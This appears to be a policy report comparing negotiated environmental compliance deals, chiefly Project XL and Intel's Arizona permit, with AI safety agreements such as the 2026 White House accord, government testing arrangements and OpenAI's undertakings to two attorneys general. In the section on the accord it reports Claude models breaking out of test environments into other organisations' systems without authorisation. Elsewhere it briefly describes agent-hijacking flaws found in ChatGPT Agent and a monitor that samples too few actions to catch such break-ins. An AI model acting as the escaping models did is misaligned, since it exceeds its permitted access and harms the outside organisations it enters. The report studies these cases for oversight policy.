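# Lessons from negotiated environmental compliance deals for firm-by-firm AI safety agreements

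## What is a negotiated compliance deal, and what kinds are there?

A negotiated compliance deal is an agreement between a regulator and one or more companies on what the companies will do to protect the public. Some deals replace a general rule for one company, some apply where no rule exists, and some produce the text of a new rule. Environmental regulators in the United States and Europe have made many of them since the early 1990s, and economists and lawyers have had time to study the results. Governments now negotiate in similar ways with artificial intelligence (AI) companies, especially frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The AI deals are too new to have a comparable record, so this report looks at the environmental ones.

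### Ordinary regulation

The usual alternative to a deal is one rule for everybody, an approach commonly called "command and control". Susskind and Secunda's *The Risks and the Advantages of Agency Discretion* describes how this works at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency, or a state acting for it, gives a facility a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may release and sometimes names the equipment it must use. The facility files regular reports on its emissions. Officials screen the reports, occasionally visit the site to check their accuracy, and pass violations to lawyers who sue.

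According to EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement*, a company is liable in civil law as soon as a violation exists, whether or not it knew about the rule. Civil penalties aim to recover what the company gained by not complying, plus an amount for the seriousness of the offence. A court can also order the company to install the missing equipment, and a person who knowingly breaks the law can go to prison. Inspections benefit honest competitors as well as neighbours, and the aims stated in EPA's *Addressing Noncompliance* include a "level playing field" for companies that obey.

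A long-standing complaint about traditional regulation is that it is rigid. In 1988, Ackerman and Stewart's *Reforming Environmental Law* argued against requiring every plant in an industry to install the best available control technology. Such rules ignore that a ton of pollution costs far more to remove at some plants than at others, and does more harm in some places than in others. Of the twelve studies of air pollution control that Ackerman and Stewart collected, seven put the cost of traditional regulation at more than four times that of the cheapest way to reach the same goal, four found an overrun of about 75 per cent, and one found 7 per cent. These studies compared regulation with an ideal that economists computed, and Ackerman and Stewart concede that the models generally overlook equipment polluters have already paid for, which exaggerates the short-term savings. They also proposed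 market incentives rather than negotiated deals. Their figures show that uniform rules are expensive, but not that negotiating plant by plant would be cheaper.

A joint study of a single refinery makes a better case for negotiation. Between 1989 and 1991 the oil company Amoco and EPA studied Amoco's plant at Yorktown, Virginia. Their report, *Amoco/USEPA Pollution Prevention Project* (1991), found that the refinery could achieve about 97 per cent of the reductions that the law required for about 25 per cent of the cost, provided that it had one target for the whole site and could choose its own methods. Local knowledge helped identify what to control, since modelling showed that vapour from loading ships exposed nearby homes to more of the refinery's hydrocarbons than any other source did. But the report also found that EPA lacked the skills to judge whether a site-wide plan satisfied laws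 that Congress had written separately for air, water and waste, so monitoring and enforcement would be harder.

That warning is close to the main defence of uniform rules. Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, argues that standards built on available technology are easier to issue, easier to enforce and more even-handed than the alternatives. An inspector can see whether a filter is in place, but the inspector and the company can disagree about whether a tailored plan works better than the filter would have, and the company usually knows more. Economists have not settled whether uniform or tailored standards are better in general. *The Ambiguous Case for Letting Regulators Tailor Standards* identifies settings in which treating firms equally is efficient and others in which it is not.

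### Three kinds of bargain

Writers on environmental policy usually sort deals by how much the government is involved. Both the OECD and *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, from the Italian research institute FEEM, distinguish promises polluters make on their own, schemes an agency designs and firms may join, and agreements industry and government negotiate. Sorting deals by what happens to the binding rule is more helpful for working out who gains. The parties can set aside an existing rule, act where there is none, or write one together.

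Project XL, which EPA launched in 1995, is the standard example of a deal that sets a rule aside. EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1995) explains that a company could ask for a waiver from a rule that still bound others if it committed itself to better environmental results than full compliance would have brought. The result was a firm-specific agreement, a written deal that sets terms for one company alone. The company saves money, and *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (Steinzor 1996) points out that it also gets faster decisions and fewer repeat reviews when it changes its processes. It may also gain an advantage over rivals that still bear the full cost of the rule, an effect analysed in *Tailored Regulation* (Blackman and Boyd 2000). The public gains only if the new results are better than those the rule would have delivered, and only by the difference. If there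 is no real improvement, the public has given up the rule's protection for nothing. Breach has a clear remedy, at least on paper, because the old rule remains in force and EPA planned to hold back enforcement only while the company kept its commitments.

Where there is no binding rule to be excused from, a company simply makes a promise. In the mid-1990s, German industry associations promised climate measures with targets adding up to a 20 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2005, but no individual company had its own target. Many such promises are made through voluntary programmes, which set common terms that firms can choose whether to accept. The company gets goodwill, a hearing with officials and perhaps some years without a law. The public may get action sooner than it would through legislation. If the company breaks its promise, there is often no legal consequence, and the government can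 only embarrass it or threaten a binding rule. However, some agreements called "voluntary" are contracts with penalties, so the label alone is not a reliable guide to whether a deal is enforceable.

Negotiated rulemaking is another kind of deal, in which an agency convenes a committee of affected parties to seek consensus on a draft rule for a whole industry. EPA's Common Sense Initiative of 1994 came close to this. Its consensus committees for six industries, from car manufacturing to printing, recommended changes to regulations but did not issue them. A company on a rulemaking committee gains influence over the wording but no exemption, and its competitors face the same rule. The public gets a binding rule informed by people who know the machinery, but those people may also have decided how strict the rule is. A company that later breaks the rule faces the ordinary penalties, whether or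 not it sat on the committee.

Arrangements can combine these forms. EPA's 1995 notice described a Dutch system in which government and trade associations negotiated targets for whole industries, then carried them out through enforceable agreements with individual plants.

The main AI arrangements fit this scheme imperfectly. Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements are waivers, in the form of contracts that adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. However, Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the applicant to show potential consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks, rather than better protection than the rule would give. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a promise without a rule. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating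 ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Agreements to let the government test models are also promises without a rule, since the June 2026 executive order on vetting models before release makes participation voluntary for developers (Newsday, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a jointly written rule. AI companies helped draft the code, and although they may decline to sign it, the EU's AI Act binds them anyway.

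Sorting the deals this way helps avoid the common mistake of treating evidence about one kind as evidence about all. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which draws on case studies, doubts that such schemes do much for the environment in many cases and rates most of them as poor value for money. That verdict doesn't automatically carry over to every AI agreement, because each kind of deal has a different alternative. A failed waiver leaves people with less protection than the law already gave them, while a failed promise leaves them roughly where they were, unless it held off a law that would otherwise have passed. A jointly written rule has to be compared with the rule the agency would have written alone. So if members of a voluntary programme cut pollution no faster than other firms, that is only weak evidence about whether Utah should waive a rule for a chatbot.

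### Terms for judging a deal

The size of a promised improvement depends on the baseline, the level of pollution or risk it is measured against. Steinzor found that EPA had left this open in Project XL, so companies could start from their actual emissions, the emissions their permits allowed, or the emissions they expected after expanding. A hypothetical plant emits 80 tons a year, has a permit for 100 and expects to emit 120 after adding a production line. If it offers to stay below 90, that is a 10 per cent cut from its permit and a 25 per cent cut from its forecast, but it still allows the plant to pollute more than it does now. Using actual emissions as the baseline can give an old, dirty plant credit for cuts that stricter limits were about to require anyway, while using a forecast can reward a company for an expansion that may never happen.

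Even the actual figure can be hard to establish. At Yorktown, the existing estimates were not good enough for a chemical-by-chemical account of the site, so the project team spent about a year and $1 million taking some 1,000 samples. Without such measurements, neither side of a negotiation knows exactly what it is giving up or getting.

The background threat is the chance that a binding rule will follow if companies don't make a voluntary deal. Companies sign these deals because the alternative may be a tax or a stricter law. The threat can be faint. Basu describes the White House accord as referring only vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

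Transaction costs are the time and money the parties spend reaching and approving an agreement. Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, in *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, surveyed people who had negotiated XL deals and found an average cost per project of $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for EPA's regional office, or $460,000 in all. In their economic model, a company joins only if the deal saves it more than the negotiation costs. The more the negotiation costs, the more the regulator has to concede to bring the company in, and the less room it has to demand cleaner performance.

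High costs also affect which firms take part. Nearly all the firms in that sample were large, which can create a selection effect, the error that arises when firms that join a programme already differ from those that stay out. Suppose big companies with new equipment join, and their emissions then fall faster than everyone else's. The programme may have caused the difference, or those companies' emissions might have fallen faster anyway. Simply comparing members with non-members would not show which explanation is right.

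Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. It need not involve bribery or even bad faith. Steinzor's account of the early XL programme suggests how it could begin: the staff in charge lacked technical expertise, their superiors judged them by how fast they got projects running, and companies sent in long "wish lists" of exemptions. Steinzor was writing about drafts, and allowed that regulators might strike out the worst requests before approval, so the account is stronger evidence of pressure on regulators than of actual capture.

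One possible safeguard is a third-party check, meaning an inspection, audit or evaluation by someone who is neither the company nor the regulator. Utah's AI office audits its own participants, but those audits do not count because the office is a party to the agreement. For the Yorktown project, the research institute Resources for the Future assembled outside scientists who reviewed the sampling, analysis and conclusions. In the AI field, the White House accord calls for outside evaluators. The government's separate vetting scheme has a more basic problem, because outsiders can hardly check whether the parties are keeping to terms they have not seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework in September 2026.

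When Clinton announced the first XL projects (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he praised them for letting companies meet tough standards in ways that made sense to them, without a government rule book. Steinzor reports that EPA staff had a motto for the program: "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." Both descriptions are fair, because the company may do what the law forbids its competitors to do, and in return it promises the public a better result. Despite the criticism, Steinzor thought such deals could improve on ordinary regulation if strong baseline standards stood behind them. For both polluters and AI developers, the question is whether such deals give the public stronger protection than it would otherwise have had or lead to regulatory capture.

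## What safety terms have AI companies agreed with governments?

Most safety agreements between AI companies and governments are promises that no court would enforce. The main exception is the undertakings OpenAI gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it needed their consent to restructure. The other agreements differ in how much the companies promised, how much of the text is public and who checks compliance.

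### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Later announcements list SpaceX as the party instead of xAI, which it now owns. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Some reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

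All six companies accepted the same terms, so the accord is a small voluntary programme rather than a firm-specific agreement. It has four "layers":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
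2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The clause on hacking followed real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

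The weakest point in the drafting is the auditor's standard. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text of the third layer, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a monitor to review one in a thousand of its model's actions, and the monitor reliably does so, the auditor could approve it even if that rate is far too low to catch a break-in. The four layers also set no level of risk at which a company has to stop training or hold back a model, and they don't require it to show the audit to the government or the public.

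The accord also has no baseline. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had previously promised to. A signatory could therefore comply while changing very little. The accord may still matter for a company that had no outside evaluator or board committee before, but without a record of what each company was doing in September 2026, nobody will be able to tell how much the accord added.

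The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord. The government also cannot withdraw a waiver, as it could under Project XL, because these six companies received none and had no equivalent federal rule to return to. Ordinary law might still apply to some conduct. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a company could be sued for falsely telling customers it had hired an independent auditor, though it would face much less legal risk if it openly abandoned the accord.

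The companies still face the threat of legislation. They wrote that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and added that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. However, Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". This made the threat less credible. Those behind the accord also disagreed about how much it had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

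### Who oversees the accord

Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of overseeing the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice-chairs. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company or order it to hand over documents under the accord. It can make requests. When it started work in mid-October, it told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because the task force has no legal power to enforce that warning, its effect depends on what else the administration is willing to do to a company that displeases it.

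The companies may end up writing the detailed standards themselves. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. American finance has long used such bodies, and they can be strict. FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, writes rules for its members, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. Without similar legislation, an AI body could discipline only companies that had agreed to its authority, and those companies could leave.

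### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the year-end commitments also include roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

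The news site Semafor, which broke the story, judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That judgement has some merit, because a promise with no date is almost impossible to break. With a date set, anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor.

But the dates mostly concern setting things up. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, lists several gaps:

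- The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no date for finishing an audit.
- They have to set standards for their controls by 31 January, but there is no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice.
- The controls are supposed to cover models' behaviour in "critical areas", which nobody has defined.
- The White House described the measures as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet, and there is still no clear penalty for missing one.

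The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when it may not have any outside findings. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone from outside having examined any of its controls.

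The timetable also changed how the task force and the companies communicate. Faisal reports that they will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of separate channels for each firm. This should save time, but it also lets the companies agree on a common position before officials hear from any of them, and it could make it harder for the task force to learn that one company is doing much worse than the others.

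### Testing agreements with single developers

The agreements most like the firm-by-firm environmental deals are older and less well known. They allow a government centre to test a company's models. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become CAISSI.

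NIST announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records the parties' intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. According to NIST's announcement, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The two sides would also jointly research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

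NIST published that summary rather than the memoranda. It omits most of the terms a lawyer would want to know, such as how many days before release the testers get a model, whether they may publish their findings without the company's consent, and how either side can end the arrangement. It includes no commitment by the companies to wait for the results before releasing a model, or to act on them.

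Some of the testing has become public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken remote control of the systems it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account of a success, and companies have less reason to publicise cases where they rejected the testers' advice. Still, it shows that access can be useful even when the testers have no power to order anything, at least when the flaw is easy to fix and the company wants it fixed.

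In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft joined these testing arrangements although it had stayed out of the accord. The centre had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, which put national security first. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with some or all of the safeguards removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

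The June 2026 executive order then added a more general voluntary scheme. Developers can give national-security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities, but the government gains no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the framework for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks in August. The framework was still unpublished in September, when advocates were asking to see it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

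Unlike the accord, these arrangements let government specialists test the model itself. But they set no fixed consequence for a bad result. If the testers find that a model can do serious damage, they can tell the company and other parts of the government, but the company still decides whether to release it.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI made firmer promises in 2025 because it needed two state attorneys general to accept its restructuring plan. It was founded in 2015 as a non-profit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. The plan was to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California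 could have gone to court to oppose the plan.

They chose to negotiate. On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, together with the commitments that OpenAI had made. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded a memorandum of understanding with the company, which is also public. The main safety terms in Jennings's statement are these:

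- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the new company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
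- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get on safety.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

This agreement is fully firm-specific and much stronger than the accord. The accord's board committees receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems, while OpenAI's committee has an express power to stop a release. An attorney general also has reason to enforce the terms. If OpenAI ignored them, the attorney general could ask a court to step in, relying on the commitments themselves and on the state's authority over charitable assets. No one has yet tested such a claim in court, and it would be very hard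 to prove that directors had secretly considered profit.

The undertakings are also narrow. They settle who makes safety decisions at OpenAI and what those people may take into account, but they set no safety standard that a model has to meet. The committee may halt a release but does not have to. Its members are directors of OpenAI's own foundation, so it is not a third-party check, and Jennings's list includes no outside auditor. Outsiders may not find out whether the committee uses its power. For example, Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, but they attribute the decision only to the company.

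Other states could not easily copy this deal for other developers. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted permission for a specific transaction. Google, Meta and Nvidia were never charities, so they need no such permission.

### Two broader pledges

Before the 2026 accord, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nvidia was among eight more companies that joined that September. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had therefore made the earlier commitments, which were broader than the accord in some respects. The companies promised to have both insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They intended the commitments to last until regulations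 on substantially the same issues came into force, an unusually clear end date for such a pledge. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, but researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them.

The main international counterpart is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies had signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's article that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

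### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Enforceability | Publication | Outside checks | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | No penalty | Full text | Outside testers before release | When regulations on the same issues take effect |
| Testing agreements with single developers (from August 2024) | Memoranda of understanding; no known penalty | Summaries of the terms; some test results | Government testers, with no power to block a release | None announced |
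| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California (October 2025) | An attorney general could sue; untested in court | Terms public | Attorneys general receive notice of governance changes; no outside auditor in Delaware's list | None in Delaware's list |
| Federal testing framework (August 2026) | Voluntary; no power to block a release | Unpublished as of September 2026 | Government cybersecurity tests | Not public |
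| White House accord (September 2026), with the December deadlines | No penalty | Accord and deadlines public; no duty to publish audits | An auditor that each company hires; no date for finishing an audit | None stated |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No deadlines or common risk limits | Public declaration | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None reported |

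## How did Project XL work, and what did its deals deliver?

In about 50 Project XL projects, EPA tried out baselines and penalties for at least part of what each company promised. Most AI safety agreements have neither. The first companies to finish the process largely kept their promises, but some of those promises were so loose that keeping them proved little. The more ambitious proposals took years to negotiate or failed.

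### A programme without a statute

President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced Project XL in March 1995 as one of 25 reforms of environmental regulation. Republicans had just won control of Congress and wanted to cut regulation much further. EPA had already started the Common Sense Initiative, but Wiessner (2002) writes in *Regulatory Innovation* that its results were years off and the White House needed a faster answer. Wiessner was a lawyer for a Minnesota environmental group that took part in three XL projects. Lund (2000), who managed the programme for EPA, gives a much friendlier account in *Project XL* but concedes that its designers sought very little outside advice before the announcement.

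In May 1995 EPA published eight criteria for judging proposals:

- better environmental results
- cost savings and less paperwork
- support from stakeholders, such as neighbours, local government and environmental groups
- innovation, especially preventing pollution across air, water and waste together
- transferability to other sites
- feasibility
- monitoring, reporting and evaluation
- no shifting of risk from one group of people to another

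The White House had also said that each company's alternative plan must be enforceable. That condition was not listed separately among the eight, and it later caused some of the hardest arguments.

Congress never passed a law to create XL, so EPA had only the powers that existing statutes gave it. It could change or reinterpret its own regulations, but it could not excuse a company from an act of Congress. Many companies had expected more, because early publicity included talk of throwing away the rule book.

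The missing statute also exposed companies to lawsuits, because American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters who break them. Steinzor explains that EPA's original plan to hold back enforcement would not have stopped a neighbour or a competitor from suing. EPA therefore turned to permits, waivers and special rules that changed what the law required of the plant. Someone could still challenge EPA's decision in court, but the company was no longer breaking the law by following its agreement.

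### From proposal to agreement

EPA revised its procedure in 1997 and again in 1999. In the final version, a project went through five steps:

1. The company discussed its idea informally with EPA and the state, to find out whether it was worth pursuing.
2. The company wrote a proposal, with coaching from both. EPA checked its record, and a criminal investigation or an open enforcement case on the same issue ruled it out.
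3. EPA and the state reviewed the proposal and decided whether to negotiate. Either could veto it.
4. The company, the regulators and a stakeholder group negotiated a "final project agreement", while lawyers prepared whatever legal instrument the deal needed.
5. The company put the plan into effect and reported on it until the agreement ended or the parties renewed it.

The company, not EPA, organised the stakeholder group. Lund defends this arrangement because groups run by EPA would have counted as federal advisory committees, which have to follow a separate law. But the arrangement also let companies choose their own critics or have none. Steinzor cites a proposal from HADCO, which wanted to send treatment sludge to a recycler in Canada instead of a hazardous-waste plant in Pennsylvania. HADCO wrote that it had not sought active support but expected communities along the old route to welcome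 the change.

EPA tightened its rules for stakeholder participation in 1997, distinguishing people who joined the negotiations from those who only commented. It later offered stakeholder groups up to $25,000 per project for technical help. Even the direct participants had no veto. Wiessner came to think that they influenced projects less through technical details than by holding the company to its promises and the agencies to a schedule.

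The final project agreement was usually not legally binding. The binding terms went into another document, most often a permit, so each project had an enforceable part and a voluntary part. Companies sometimes made their most attractive promises in the voluntary part. When a federal regulation conflicted with a project, EPA could issue a site-specific rule, a regulation for one plant, and the state often had to pass a matching one. Steinzor worried that using these rules would weaken public involvement, because outsiders might get only 30 days to comment in writing on a deal that others had already negotiated.

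### What counted as an improvement

An XL project had to do better than current and reasonably foreseeable rules. As Steinzor complained, EPA did not at first say which baseline to use, and the choice matters even more when a company has already cleaned up voluntarily. Suppose a company's plant has a permit to emit 100 tons a year. The plant used to emit 70, but the company installed a filter that no rule required, and it now emits 40. The company plans to double production, which would raise emissions to 80, and offers a cap of 60.

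| Baseline | Tons a year | Effect of a 60-ton cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted emissions | 100 | 40% lower | Passes |
| Projected emissions after expansion | 80 | 25% lower | Passes |
| Emissions before the voluntary filter | 70 | 14% lower | Passes |
| Actual emissions now | 40 | 50% higher | Fails |

The company has a fair complaint that the last test leaves it worse off for installing the filter early, since it could have waited and offered the same equipment as its XL improvement. But its neighbours can also fairly object to up to 20 tons more pollution each year under a programme that promised cleaner air.

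In April 1997 EPA mostly took the neighbours' side. Under its new three-step test, EPA would set a baseline from current performance, compare it with the performance the company projected under XL, and then weigh less measurable benefits, such as lower water use or better worker health. A project had to match the baseline before those benefits could count. The baseline included voluntary controls, so the plant in the example would fail, although EPA could give some credit for past good conduct at the third step. EPA also wanted improvements in proportion to the freedom a company asked for.

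The new test still left room for judgement. EPA counted Exxon's faster clean-up of a contaminated site as superior performance, and did the same for HADCO's promise to spend its savings on environmental projects. It allowed companies to trade one kind of pollution for another if they could show a clear benefit, but named no method for comparing the risks. Steinzor had warned that such trades could hide harm, since a company with one cap for a whole class of chemicals could release less of the mild ones and more of the toxic ones. New plants, such as Intel's in Arizona, had no current performance to measure.

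### The Intel deal

Intel opened a chip factory called Fab 12 on a 720-acre site in Chandler, Arizona, in 1996. A typical Intel plant changed its process chemicals 35 to 40 times a year and started a new generation of chips every 18 to 30 months, according to EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (2001). Ordinary air permits could require a review before each change, and some reviews took longer than developing the product. In June 1995 Intel asked for a single set of caps covering the whole site. EPA had hoped to finish XL negotiations within six months, but the parties signed Intel's agreement in November 1996, almost 17 months after the proposal.

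Intel negotiated with EPA, the state, the county, the city, the Gila River Indian Community and four members of the public. The resulting permit let Intel change chemicals and equipment, and even build another chip factory, without a new air review as long as the site stayed under its caps. EPA estimated that this could spare the company 30 to 50 reviews a year. Krupnick and Mazurek (1998) suggest in *Intel's XL Permit* that the time saved may have been worth more to Intel than cheaper pollution control.

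Intel's freedom had limits. The draft permit that EPA posted in August 1996 required equipment that removed at least 80 per cent of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), the solvent vapours that help form smog. Before using certain new chemicals, Intel had to model how much would reach the edge of its property and compare the result with Arizona's health guidelines. County inspectors could enter the site and take samples.

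The permit also set out how to calculate emissions. Intel had to assume that all the VOCs it used escaped into the air, except those it collected as waste. This method was cautious and fairly easy to check. The figures for hazardous pollutants depended on Intel's tests of its own machines. Some of the data behind those figures were confidential, so only regulators and others bound by secrecy rules could review them.

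Two weeks before the signing, EPA (1996) told Arizona's regulators that the Intel permit complied with the county's existing rules, which the county had interpreted more flexibly than usual. The permit was therefore not strictly a waiver, and the county could perhaps have offered similar terms without XL. EPA called the conditions experimental and said it would "strongly object" to other applicants getting them before anyone had evaluated the results.

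### NRDC's objections

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national environmental group, had sent EPA 17 numbered objections to the deal on 3 July 1996. Its main complaint was that nobody had shown that the caps would give better results than normal permitting. It pointed out that in 1993 all but one of the industry's chip plants had reported emissions of inorganic hazardous pollutants below the proposed cap. The table lists the most important objections, EPA's answers and the terms that followed.

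| Objection from NRDC | Reply from EPA | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per unit of production should not rise | Agreed; Intel would commit to this | In the final agreement, but not among the permit's caps |
| The inorganic cap is higher than almost every plant's emissions | Compare actual emissions with actual emissions, not with a cap | Cap stayed at 10 tons |
| The caps leave room for a second, unbuilt factory | Covering the whole site makes them stricter | Still covered the whole site |
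| Independent experts should help set caps through a study of how to prevent pollution | Supported the general idea, but not the specific mechanism | A stakeholder group continued to meet |
| The risk study compares annual limits with one-hour guidelines | Did not address the mismatch | August draft used annual or 24-hour guidelines |
| Intel should pay a fixed fine per excess ton and have a lower cap the next year | No direct answer | No such formula in the August draft |

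Two of the later terms, the production-based commitment and the use of longer-term health guidelines, match what NRDC had asked for. The August draft also counted acids and chlorine that formed during manufacturing, which NRDC had feared Intel might leave out. EPA wrote that the group's points had helped shape its position, but that doesn't prove NRDC's letter caused any of these changes, since the parties may already have been considering them. The main caps didn't change, so NRDC had more success with how the parties would measure and report pollution than with how much Intel could emit.

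### What the caps proved

Intel stayed under every cap from 1997 to 1999. EPA's figures, below, are in tons a year. Since there were no earlier emissions to use as a baseline, EPA estimated what an ordinary permit for a small pollution source might have allowed.

| Pollutant | Estimated ordinary limit | XL cap | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCs | Under 50 | 40 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
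| Nitrogen oxides | Under 50 | 49 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Carbon monoxide | Under 100 | 49 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Fine particles | Under 70 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Organic hazardous pollutants | 25, including inorganic | 10 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

These results show that Intel complied with its permit, but not that the permit reduced pollution. VOC emissions could have more than doubled without exceeding the 40-ton cap, and nitrogen oxide emissions could have risen fivefold. If Intel would also have emitted about 16 tons of VOCs under an ordinary permit, the XL cap did not reduce VOC emissions in those years. The XL cap for nitrogen oxides was barely stricter than the estimated limit under an ordinary permit.

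The best defence of a high cap is that it restrains growth. Under normal rules, Intel could have applied for more permits as it expanded, and NRDC itself called a single lasting cap the deal's main environmental benefit. But NRDC also warned that the cap might not last, because Intel could use its freedom to build and then leave the agreement to seek looser terms.

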